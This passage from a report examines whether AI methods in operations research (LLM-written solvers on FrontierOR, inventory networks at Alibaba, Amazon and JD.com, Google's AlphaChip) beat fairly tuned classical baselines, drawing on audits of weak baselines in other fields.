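In these studies, the language model improves one part of a solver that experts built. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests whether a model can design the whole algorithm. Its 180 tasks come from operations research papers and are described in plain language, without formulas. The model writes a complete program, which may call Gurobi. The program succeeds on an instance if its solution is valid, has an objective value at most 1% worse than Gurobi's, and takes no longer to compute. The program and Gurobi each run on one processor core for at most one hour.

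The researchers also wrote their own versions of the specialized algorithms from the source papers as a stronger baseline. The table shows success rates for programs written in one attempt, with only runtime errors corrected.

| Author of the program | All tasks, against Gurobi | All tasks, against paper algorithms | Hard tasks, against Gurobi | Hard tasks, against paper algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
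| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 22% | 51% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 17% | 36% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 16% | 23% | 4% |
| Experts (paper algorithms) | 63% | – | 67% | – |

Claude Fable 5's overall success rate almost halves with the stronger baseline. The difference is mainly speed, since its solutions were within 1% of the specialized algorithm's on 58% of instances. Its success rate against Gurobi is higher on the hard tasks than overall because Gurobi nearly always uses the full hour on them, so it is easy to beat on speed. Gurobi had not proved its solution optimal on 52% of the large instances.

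Language models may also remember the source papers. Given only a paper's title, Claude Fable 5 could describe details of the algorithm for 103 of the 180 papers. But excluding the tasks based on those papers raised its success rate slightly, to 42%, so memory does not seem to explain its results.

Repeated improvement helped much more. On the hard tasks, three search systems revised the best one-shot programs up to 20 times, practicing on one large instance per task. On the other four instances, the best system raised the success rate against Gurobi from 51% to 78%. The rate for the paper algorithms was 67%, but the two were not compared directly, and the researchers' Python versions of those algorithms may be slower than the originals. On the practice instances the best system's rate was 98%, so testing on those would have overstated the result by 20 percentage points.

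Language models may find small, well-studied problems easier. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), whose title gives its main result, includes 34 of the inventory instances that Gijsbrechts and colleagues used to test A3C. On the lost-sales instances, a near-optimal algorithm would beat A3C but could improve little on the capped base-stock rule, which was already within 1.5% of the optimum on the six instances with known results.

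A competition in early 2027 will test these abilities on hidden instances. In *The FrontierOR Challenge*, Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) plan to run each team's programs on two processor cores for at most five minutes per instance. The final will use new problems from outside the benchmark, which should reduce the influence of memorized papers. Scores will compare the objective value of each program's solution with that of a reference solution, and the organizers acknowledge that weak references will inflate the scores.

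### AlphaEvolve and a classical reply

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop to improve whole programs. One result was a rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. According to Google DeepMind, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. This gain over the previous rule is valuable at Google's scale, but it doesn't show how much a well-tuned classical rule would have recovered.

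AlphaEvolve also improved the best-known results on several mathematical problems. Within weeks, according to CVRPLib, researchers beat four of these results with FICO Xpress, a commercial solver similar to Gurobi. Such solvers had been available for years, so the earlier records on those four problems were probably weak baselines.

Gideoni and colleagues tested their simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The version that reuses earlier programs matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of them. A better formulation mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best-known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, all three methods they tried reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

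### Records after the CVRPLib challenge

Irfan Mahmutogullari, an independent researcher, set the two AI-assisted records on challenge instances in November 2026. CVRPLib also credits him with records on four of the Belgian instances, set in the same way. He started from the previous record plan in all six cases, so much of the new plans' quality came from earlier classical searches.

No other entry between 4 and 25 November mentions AI. Most of the new records are for routing with delivery windows, and many came from Francesco Saccomanno of the University of Calabria, who combined SISRs with re-optimization of small regions. SISRs, VRPAgent's main rival, is therefore still a competitive starting point. But the entries describe each method in a sentence at most, and some not at all, so the log doesn't show how many of these solvers contain code written by a language model.

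## Results from systems in daily use

A field result comes from a company that uses a new method to make real decisions. It reflects much that simulations and benchmarks leave out, such as late deliveries and managers who overrule the software. But it measures the gain over the method the company used before, so a large gain can mean that the new method is good, that the old one was poor, or both.

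The most detailed results concern inventory at the online retailers Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com. The stockout rate is the percentage of days on which a product runs out. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, so a product that averages 300 units in stock and ten sales a day has a turnover time of 30 days. A company can easily improve one of these measures by letting the other get worse, so a fair test has to include both.

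### Four ways to estimate a field gain

Nobody can observe what the incumbent would have done with the same products on the same days. Researchers estimate it in four main ways, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- Randomized test: chance decides which products the new method manages. With thousands of products, the two groups are alike on average, so a clear difference in results must come from the method.
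- Difference-in-differences: the company chooses the products, and researchers subtract the change in a comparison group from the change in the chosen group. This removes lasting differences between the groups, but it fails if they would have developed differently anyway.
- Simulated counterfactual: the new method manages everything, and a simulator estimates how the incumbent would have performed. The result is only as good as the simulator.
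- Before-and-after comparison: researchers compare the new method with an earlier period, so any change in demand, prices or suppliers counts as part of the gain.

Suppose turnover time falls from 30 days to 24 under the new method, and from 30 to 28 in a comparison group. A before-and-after comparison gives a gain of six days, but difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's two-day gain and gives four.

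Randomizing products works because an order for one product usually has little effect on the others. In ride-hailing, *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (Real World Data Science, 2022) explains, sending a driver to one passenger changes which drivers are near the next. Two algorithms running in the same city at once would therefore interfere with each other. Companies can instead run a switchback test, which switches a whole city back and forth between the algorithms. Lyft did this for weeks in most of its markets to test a reinforcement-learning method that matches drivers with passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* puts the benefit at more than $30 million a year. According to Kellogg Insight (2023), it came from making better use of drivers, not from more customers. The gain is relative to Lyft's previous matching algorithm,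 which may or may not have been a strong baseline.

### A base-stock rule inside a network

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that orders stock for Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform. Since October 2025, the network has managed every product that Alibaba itself sells there. This covers over 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

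Alibaba had used deep reinforcement learning (DRL) for some products since 2020, but each group of similar products needed its own network, and the system needed a dedicated team of scientists. Alibaba therefore kept many products on a two-step method that forecasts demand and then calculates the best order with standard optimization tools. A team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain the two-step method.

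An ordinary DRL network sets the order quantity directly and has to learn from scratch that a full warehouse calls for a small order. DeepStock builds this in with the base-stock formula:

order = max(target − units on hand and on order, 0)

The network sets only the target, which can change from one order to the next. A second formula ties the target to demand:

target = c1 × f1 + c2 × f2 + c3 × f3 + c4 × f4 + c5

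Here f1 to f4 are past and forecast demand over shorter and longer periods, and the network sets the five coefficients. In a simplified example with two demand figures, a product has been selling 10 units a day and the forecast is 14. With coefficients of 3 and 5, the target is 3 × 10 + 5 × 14 = 100 units. If 80 are on hand or on order, the order is for 20. Because the target rises with sales, a single network can handle both slow and fast sellers.

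DeepStock is therefore a hybrid method. The formulas make sensible orders much easier to find without ruling out any ordering policy, since the network could learn to undo them.

The main benefit of using the base-stock formula is less tuning. DDPG, the DRL algorithm that Alibaba chose, has at least ten settings that may need adjusting, and one training run on Alibaba's data takes about 24 hours. In a small artificial problem, it took 17 combinations of settings before DDPG beat a differentiable simulator, the approach behind Amazon's DirectBackprop. When both methods used the base-stock formula, it took 11. For PPO, another DRL algorithm, the number fell from 32 to 7.

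Xie and colleagues then tested DDPG and the differentiable simulator on Alibaba's sales records, with ten training runs for each version. In training, Alibaba treats one percentage point of stockout rate as worth about two days of turnover time, so the two measures can be combined:

score = turnover time in days + 2 × stockout rate in percentage points

The table shows how much worse each version scored than the best one.

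| What the network sets | DDPG | Differentiable simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Order quantity | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| Base-stock target | 18.5 | 1.6 |
| Coefficients for the order | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Coefficients for the target | 0 (best) | 4.1 |

Without the formulas, DDPG performed much worse than the differentiable simulator, but with both formulas it performed slightly better. The differentiable simulator did best with the base-stock formula alone, so the same structure does not suit every algorithm.

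All eight versions are networks, and the published test includes neither Alibaba's two-step method nor a tuned base-stock rule. The test therefore shows how to build a good network, but it leaves open whether Alibaba needed a network.

### From the pilot to the full rollout

Alibaba first tried DeepStock in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, turnover time fell by 9.53 days and the stockout rate by 0.83 percentage points. But Alibaba had picked these products because their stock levels were a problem. Such products often improve anyway, for example when a surplus from one bad order gradually sells. Subtracting the change in the other 90% doesn't remove this effect, because Alibaba hadn't picked those products for their problems.

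In April 2025, Alibaba moved all imported products and 87% of domestic ones to DeepStock. Because this left few products for comparison, it simulated how the incumbents would have performed that month, using the actual delivery times and intervals between orders. DeepStock's turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no detectable difference in the stockout rate.

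Some of the incumbents were earlier DRL systems, and others were two-step methods. For imported products, the two-step method searched thoroughly for the best order. There were too many domestic products for that, so the method used a cruder, faster search for them. Xie and colleagues give this as one reason the gain was larger for domestic products. The contrast is even clearer among products in the same sales category. The table shows the change in turnover time, in days, for each category from the fastest sellers (A+) to the slowest (Z).

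| Products | A+ | A | B | C | D | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | −1.36 | −0.82 | −1.02 | −1.27 | – | – |
| Domestic | −4.04 | −3.81 | −2.93 | −2.23 | −2.13 | −0.64 |

In the four categories with figures for both imported and domestic products, the gain was about two to five times as large for domestic products. The two groups differ in other ways, such as delivery times, but a cruder existing method for domestic products would produce this pattern.

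The rollout figures compare DeepStock's real results with simulated results for the incumbent, so any error in the simulator distorts only one side. Alibaba could check for this by running DeepStock through the same simulator and comparing the output with its real results, but Xie and colleagues report no such check. Even so, the rollout is better evidence about a typical product than the pilot is. The pilot's difference-in-differences design is normally stronger, but Alibaba applied it to products chosen for their problems.

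### What the saving is worth

Alibaba estimates that the rollout reduced its stock by 350 million RMB, assuming an average stock worth 5 billion RMB:

350 million / 5 billion = 7%

This frees the 350 million only once. The yearly saving is the cost of the capital that Alibaba no longer ties up in stock, which it puts at about 13.3 million RMB:

13.3 million / 350 million = 3.8% a year

Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, converts these amounts to $50 million less stock and savings of over $1.8 million a year. The yearly saving averages about 13 RMB, or less than $2, for each of a million combinations of product and warehouse. The estimate leaves out savings on storage and spoilage, and the cost of the staff and computers that run the system.

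The third result is that turnover time for imported products in July and August 2025 was 20% shorter than a year earlier. If one or two days correspond to 7%, the stock lasts roughly two to four weeks, and 20% would be about three to six days. The April simulation found a gain of only one day for imported products, so much of the 20% probably had other causes. Xie and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't rigorously control for other changes between the two years.

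### Amazon's randomized test

Amazon's test had the strongest design. *Deep Inventory Management* reports that Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to either DirectBackprop or the production system, which used a newsvendor rule. Over 26 weeks, DirectBackprop reduced stock by 12% (±6 percentage points), with no statistically significant change in revenue. Amazon published this field test in 2022, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the inventory evidence before DeepStock as limited to benchmarks.

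The paper doesn't say what the 6 points represent. If they are the usual 95% margin, the true reduction is probably between 6% and 18%. The paper also gives no margin for revenue. A drop in sales too small to detect could still cost more than the lower stock saves.

Still, the test is good evidence that the network needed less stock than the existing system. It is less clear how much of the gain would remain against a better rule, because the plain newsvendor rule was a weak baseline in Amazon's own simulations.

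### Two field tests at JD.com

In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, Qi, Shi and colleagues calculated what quantity would have been best for each past order, given the demand and delivery delay that followed. They then trained a network to predict this quantity from the information available when the order was due to be placed. The method already in use had two steps and used machine learning for its forecasts.

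The field test ran for about a month from 30 March 2020, on tea sets, baking supplies and similar goods. Retail teams volunteered 6,097 combinations of product and distribution centre, and the researchers matched them with similar ones that stayed with the incumbent. Holding cost was 26% lower with the network. But the volunteered products had already cost 12% less to hold in the month before the test. Difference-in-differences corrects for this:

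expected cost without the network = 688 + (810 − 787) = 711

saving = (711 − 598) / 711 = 16%

The total cost, which includes an estimated cost of stockouts, was 40% lower in the direct comparison and 37% lower after the same correction.

On JD.com's own simulator, the network saved only 9%. The simulation used 2019 data on food and snack products, while the field test ran as China's economy was starting to recover from the first months of the pandemic. The results differed most in the stockout rate, which fell by about a third in the field but hardly changed in the simulation.

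Human decisions may explain part of this difference. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger pilot on similar products from May to August 2020, in which the comparison group used manual replenishment. Managers at first accepted 14% of the network's orders, measured by value, without changing them, and about 71% two months later. If managers also adjusted the orders from JD.com's existing algorithm in April, part of the measured gain is over the managers' decisions rather than over the algorithm.

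*AI vs. human buyers* (2023) reports that an earlier DRL system at Alibaba reduced both stock and stockouts compared with the incumbent human buyers. By the time of DeepStock, the incumbents were algorithms, so the gains in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

*ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes JD.com's newer network, which first learns to imitate orders from a classical optimization model and then improves through reinforcement learning. In September 2025 the network managed 331 snack products. Managers chose them, favouring those whose orders needed little human intervention. Compared with similar products, these had 30% lower holding costs, a turnover time 5.27 days shorter, and a share of days in stock 2.29 percentage points higher.

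These gains also shrink when the researchers allow for earlier differences. Compared with September 2024, holding cost rose by 22.05% in the comparison group and by 3.7% with the network:

1.037 / 1.2205 = 0.85

The saving is therefore 15%, half the first figure. The gain in turnover time falls to 4.07 days and the gain in availability to 0.47 points. Other differences between the two groups of products may have developed in the year between measurements.

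### Could a classical rule have done the same?

None of the inventory field tests had a third group of products managed with a tuned classical method. Amazon and JD.com tested other classical rules on historical data, which gives some idea of what such a group might have shown. The figures for Amazon are rewards, so higher is better, and the other figures are costs, so lower is better.

| Data | Incumbent's method | Other classical rule | Network | Share of the network's gain that the rule achieves |
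|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 65.5 | 74.3 | 79.3 | 64% |
| JD.com, simulator, 2019 | 24,792 | 28,189 | 22,568 | none |
| JD.com, snacks, 2025 | 3,491 | 3,248 | 3,153 | 72% |

Amazon's rule divides the newsvendor target by the product's average lead time and multiplies the result by 2.5, the median lead time across all products. Nobody tuned the 2.5, so a tuned version might have come even closer to the network's performance.

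At JD.com in 2025, a neural network was compared with a base-stock formula that used the same demand forecasts and assumed that demand follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative. The formula's total cost was 7.0% lower than that of JD.com's production system and the network's was 9.7% lower, so the network's cost was only 2.9% lower than the formula's. The comparison may be a little unfair to the production system, which has to meet availability and turnover targets in each product category rather than only minimize total cost.

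An incumbent method can also be better than a textbook rule. In the 2019 simulation, a base-stock rule that assumed normally distributed demand cost 14% more than JD.com's existing two-step method, so the network's 9% gain over JD.com's method is the more relevant one.

Qi and colleagues came closest to a tuned baseline in a separate test on 2018 data. They tried two-step methods with several levels of caution in the demand forecast and kept the cheapest. The network's orders cost 9.4% less than that method's, and those of a model built from decision trees, trained on the same hindsight orders, cost 4.3% less. So nearly half of the gain came from learning orders directly instead of forecasting first, and did not require a neural network. The two-step methods also used neural networks for their forecasts, so the test compares ways of choosing an order more than neural and classical methods.

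No comparable figures exist for Alibaba. The most informative field test would randomly divide products among the existing method, a tuned classical rule and the network. Amazon had already programmed a suitable rule for its simulations, so testing that rule on a third group of products might have added little work.

### Company authors and the argument from adoption

At the time of the research, all six of the Amazon paper's authors worked at Amazon, most of the two JD.com papers' authors worked at JD.com, and three of *DeepStock*'s seven authors worked at Alibaba. Few outsiders could have run these tests, but a company can also choose which results to publish, and nobody outside the companies knows how many trials went unpublished. A trial that raises costs is unlikely to become a paper, so the published gains are probably larger than the average gain across all trials.

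Confidentiality makes the results harder to check. Xie and colleagues say that their paper and others on large deployments omit many details for this reason, and JD.com disguised the costs in its 2025 comparison. Alibaba's artificial test problems are public, but its sales records are not, so other researchers can't run a tuned base-stock rule on those records. Publications can also omit important qualifications. The *DeepStock* paper states that Alibaba chose the pilot products because they had problems, but a poster by Xie and colleagues lists the reduction of 9.53 days without mentioning how the products were chosen.

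One reply is that wide adoption is itself evidence. Alibaba uses DeepStock for all of its own products on Tmall, where a bad ordering system would soon lose money, although it could have used a simpler method. For years it kept many products on the two-step method because the earlier DRL system took too much work to maintain, so its later complete switch suggests that DeepStock solved a real problem.

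But part of that problem was maintenance. One network for all products is easier to run than a separate one for each group, which would be a reason to adopt DeepStock even if it saved no stock. A company also chooses only among the options it considered. Adoption is good evidence that DeepStock was better for Alibaba than its incumbents, but little evidence of how it compares with a tuned classical rule if Alibaba never tried one. The same limit applies to AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centers.

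Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI in Inventory Management* that practical use of DRL for inventory has so far had mixed results. JD.com launched its 2020 network for more than 9,000 of the over 10 million products on its platform, and Hu and colleagues say the company later expanded the system greatly. But when JD.com tested its next network on snacks in 2025, the existing method for them was forecast-based optimization, much like the method the 2020 network was meant to replace.

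## How often baselines are weak, and why

Plain base-stock rules, untuned LKH and basic dispatching rules have all served as weak baselines in the comparisons so far. These examples don't show how common the problem is, because critics tend to pick papers that already look doubtful. An audit avoids this bias by collecting papers under a fixed rule and applying the same test to each. The three audits below come from outside operations research.

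### Fluid equations

Engineers use partial differential equations to calculate how air, water and other fluids move. A standard solver divides space into a grid and computes the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers report that a neural network gets the answer much faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They went through the publications of 258 researchers and every article that cited either of two key papers. Of 358 candidates, 82 qualified, and 76 of those claimed to beat the standard solver. A comparison counted as fair if it followed two rules:

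- Equal accuracy or equal time: suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and one second on a coarse grid. A network that takes one second and is only as accurate as the coarse grid is 100 times faster than the fine-grid run, but it has gained nothing over the solver.
- An efficient solver: the baseline must be close to the best existing method for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. About 40 did not compare methods at equal accuracy or equal time, and 25 compared against an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so borderline cases did not inflate the 79%. But they decided themselves which solvers were efficient, and they may have missed some rarely cited articles.

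They also repeated the tests in ten articles with stronger baselines. The table shows five of the ten.

| Equation | Network's published speed | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Incompressible flow, two dimensions (another network) | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
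| Burgers' equation, one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten cases. In the other three, the network kept a smaller advantage, so a weak baseline doesn't prove that a gain is false. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple equations, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

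Published papers rarely report that a deep learning method lost to a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim drew a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that is slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only seven mentioned the speed comparison anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 mentioned speed in the abstract. This contrast exaggerates the bias, because an article had to report speed to be among the 76. Even so, seven out of 60 is a low number of papers to mention such a basic fact about the method.

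### Recommender systems and text search

Two older audits found similar problems. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) studied recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. It covered the 18 full-length papers at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep-learning method for choosing a user's top recommendations. The researchers could reproduce the results of seven.

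Researchers reran the experiments for seven recommendation networks with simple methods added, rather than judging the original baselines. They tried 35 settings for each simple method. One such method recommends what users with similar tastes liked. For six of the seven networks, a simple method often did better. On one set of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the network. The seventh network beat all the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 12 reproduced networks and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them.

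Unrepresentative test data was also a problem. One network appeared to find 50% more of the relevant films than the best simple method, but the published test data contained far more popular films than a random selection would. On new random selections, the network did worse than every personalized baseline.

*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) measured baselines in text search against an outside standard, the results of the TREC contests. These contests gave many search systems the same documents and queries, and researchers kept using this material for years afterwards. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues describe in *Relative Significance is Insufficient* how they gathered the scores from 108 papers published at two conferences between 1998 and 2008 and compared them with those of the original contest entries.

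Many papers reported improvements, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend over the decade. Armstrong and colleagues found that baselines were often worse than the median contest entry, and that only a handful of new results beat the best entry. The best entry is a harsh standard, since a system can come first in a large contest partly by luck, but this objection doesn't apply to the median. One other task, finding key web pages on a topic, did show progress. Almost ten years later, Lin (2018) wrote that researchers in the field still commonly compared their results with hand-picked baselines.

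### Applying the rates to operations research

None of these audits covers inventory, routing or scheduling. The routing studies described earlier found that neural papers often overrate OR-Tools and leave classical solvers untuned, so weak baselines are common in routing research. But none of those studies measured how common they are in a defined sample of papers, so a figure such as 79% for routing would be a guess.

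The audits also measured different things. Among articles claiming a speed gain, 79% made an unfair comparison, while a simple method could often beat six of the seven reproducible networks. If those seven were a random sample, the true share of networks that a simple method could often beat could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

Routing and scheduling have public instances with best-known solutions, a safeguard that fluid research mostly lacks. Anyone can see, for example, that a route plan is 4% above the best-known solution, whatever baseline the paper used. McGreivy and Hakim say specialists in numerical methods do too little benchmarking of this kind. The safeguard fails when researchers generate their own instances, as many neural routing papers do, or use a company's private sales records.

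The types of error found in the fluid audit carry over to optimization better than the error rates do. The most common fault the audit found was comparing a fast, rough answer with a slow, accurate one. The claim that LKH-3 takes 12 hours for one routing instance had this fault as well as the arithmetic error, because it compared POMO's time with that of a solver running to a much smaller optimality gap.

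### Why researchers choose weak baselines

Researchers usually put more work into their own method than into its rivals. Feng and colleagues warn that gains reported in combinatorial optimization can reflect this imbalance instead of a better algorithm. A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's cost varies with its settings, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the costs follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 random settings will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average:

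2.5 × 2% = 5%

A researcher who tries 100 settings for the new method and one for the baseline will therefore measure a gain of about 5% on average, even if neither method is better. For most of the recommender papers, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not find out whether or how the researchers had tuned the baselines.

Using another field's software well also takes skill. Which solver is fastest for an equation depends on the equation's parameters and details of the code, and McGreivy and Hakim say that even specialists with years of experience find it hard to predict. A machine-learning group without such a specialist will probably choose a solver that is easy to install. One article in McGreivy and Hakim's audit used a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem.

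Later papers copy weak baselines from earlier ones. Several recommender papers used a network called NCF as a state-of-the-art baseline. In the repeat test, simple methods beat NCF on one data set and a linear model beat it on the other, so beating NCF did not necessarily mean real progress. Routing papers similarly reused OR-Tools as a weak baseline. Copying a solver's old scores also produces a weak baseline, as happened with CP-SAT on the Taillard instances.

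Reviewers and employers also reward positive results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts on machine learning for such equations that mentioned results, McGreivy and Hakim found 220 with only positive results and none with only negative ones. They argue that careers in the field depend on the belief that machine learning will be useful. Reviewers can notice a weak baseline and still accept the paper, as they did with the 2020 scheduling paper *Learning to Dispatch*.

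The audits infer these causes but do not test them, so nobody knows how much each one contributes. None of them requires dishonesty. A researcher whose new method does badly will look for a bug, but one whose baseline does badly has little reason to check. Mistakes that weaken the baseline therefore survive more often than those that weaken the new method.

### Google's chip-placement claim

A long dispute over computer chips shows how hard it can be to agree on a fair test. A section of a chip can contain hundreds of large components, called macros, and millions of small logic cells. Designers first place the macros, which are often blocks of memory. Software then places the cells and routes the wires. Good positions keep the wires short and let signals arrive on time. Routing the wires for every possible layout would take too long, so Google's method uses a quick estimate:

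estimated cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion how crowded the wires are. A network places the macros one by one on a grid, and its reward is the negative of this cost. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared this method with simulated annealing, an academic program called RePlAce, and layouts that Google's engineers had refined over several weeks. In 2021, Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* that the method took less than six hours and that its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the method AlphaChip.

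Other researchers soon tested stronger baselines. A study within Google reported in 2022 that a better version of annealing beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it, and a review committee there concluded that the experiments did not support the study's claims. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), from the University of California, San Diego, was the first outside test. It also found that AlphaChip performed worse than annealing and human experts. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combined the two studies and concluded that AlphaChip performed worse than commercial software as well.

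Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the San Diego team had not run their method properly. They made four main objections:

- The team skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other chip sections. Google had used 20 of them. On one design, a network without this practice took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.
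- The team used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16.
- Training stopped before the network had finished learning.
- The test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's used technology below seven nanometres.

These are serious objections, since each of these choices could have made AlphaChip look worse than it is.

### What the second test measured

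The San Diego team responded with a larger test, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), which a journal accepted in December 2025. It used new seven-nanometre designs, the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024, 256 processes and twice the suggested amount of training. It kept eight GPUs because an earlier paper by Google researchers had recommended that setup. The team also improved the annealing baseline by running eighty searches in parallel and, at regular intervals, copying the best eight over the rest.

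The most informative comparison used Google's public seven-nanometre design and Google's program for estimating layout quality, in which lower scores are better. AlphaChip scored 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google published for this design, so the team was evidently running it correctly. Annealing scored 0.750 in a fifth of the time, with wires 14% shorter than AlphaChip's. A commercial tool from Cadence produced wires 21% shorter than AlphaChip's.

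The team then tested three open processor designs in three technologies and routed all the wires. The table counts in how many of the nine cases each rival method beat the pre-trained AlphaChip. Timing means the total delay of signals that arrive too late.

| Rival | Shorter wires than AlphaChip | Better timing than AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
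| Cadence's tool | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The counts come from the published measurements, which show AlphaChip with better timing than annealing in five cases, not the six given in the paper's text. Neither count shows which method is better on timing, because timing varies greatly between runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one design, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Wire length varied by only 1% to 2%, and Cadence's wires were 9% to 34% shorter than AlphaChip's across the nine cases.

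AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On one design it used about 21,500 processor hours, counting each GPU as ten processors and leaving out Google's pre-training. Annealing used about 900 hours, and Cadence's tool used fewer than three.

Pre-training helped on an enlarged version of Google's design with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed but the pre-trained network found a usable layout. Annealing still produced a layout with 12% shorter wires. On three smaller tests, pre-training saved little time, contrary to Google's experience.

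The weak timing results may be partly due to the estimated cost that AlphaChip minimizes. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with total delay, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Goldie and colleagues reply that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. The annealing program minimizes the same estimate, so the weak correlations affect both methods.

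### What remains contested in 2026

Google's best evidence is a May 2020 comparison on its own AI chips. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 chip sections without knowing which method had produced each one, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The blind ranking is a strength, but the chips are secret, and Goldie and colleagues say software licences prevent them from publishing the comparison.

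Both sets of results could be correct. Google trained its network on sections of its AI chips, and the San Diego team tested it on ordinary processors, so distribution shift may have hurt its performance. The team tried to reduce this problem by pre-training a network on variants of the test design, but that network did worse than Google's, perhaps because seven variants provided too little variety.

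Google also points to adoption, but as with Alibaba's stocking system, adoption doesn't show that the method beats the best alternative. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. The chip maker MediaTek has also endorsed the method, but it extended AlphaChip and combined it with standard industry practice, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

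*Nature* has stood by the paper. It added an editor's note in 2023 while it investigated, then removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum. In the meantime, an expert who had praised the work in *Nature* retracted that commentary, as Data Center Dynamics reports in *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Markov also alleges misconduct in his article, which Goldie and colleagues deny. ACM, which published a later version of the article, has attached an expression of concern and is investigating its content and disclosures.

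People on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues developed AlphaChip, and Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, helped develop RePlAce. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for a company that sells competing software and did not disclose that he had co-written the internal Google study. Readers have to take less on trust with the San Diego results than with the others, because the team published its code and data, and outside researchers have reproduced the annealing results.

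As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of Google's claims by others. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody can say the claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Research on the method continues, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) favours learning the reward from expert layouts because a good placement depends on much more than wire length. To settle the original dispute, outside engineers would have to run the improved annealing program and current commercial tools on the Google chip sections where AlphaChip won.

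## What this means for forecasts of AI's economic effect

An economist who forecasts AI's effect on output needs an estimate of how much AI saves on the work it affects. If that estimate comes from a comparison with a weak baseline, the economist may credit AI with savings that classical software could have delivered. The size of the error in the forecast depends on how much of the economy's work consists of problems like stocking and routing, and on what firms would have done without AI.

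### From a cost saving to GDP

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out a method that many other forecasters have adopted. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting:

economy-wide productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If trucking accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources.

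Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists Acemoglu's assumptions. AI could help with 20% of US tasks, automation will pay off within ten years for 23% of those, and it will save 27% of their labour costs. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost, so the gain is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.71%

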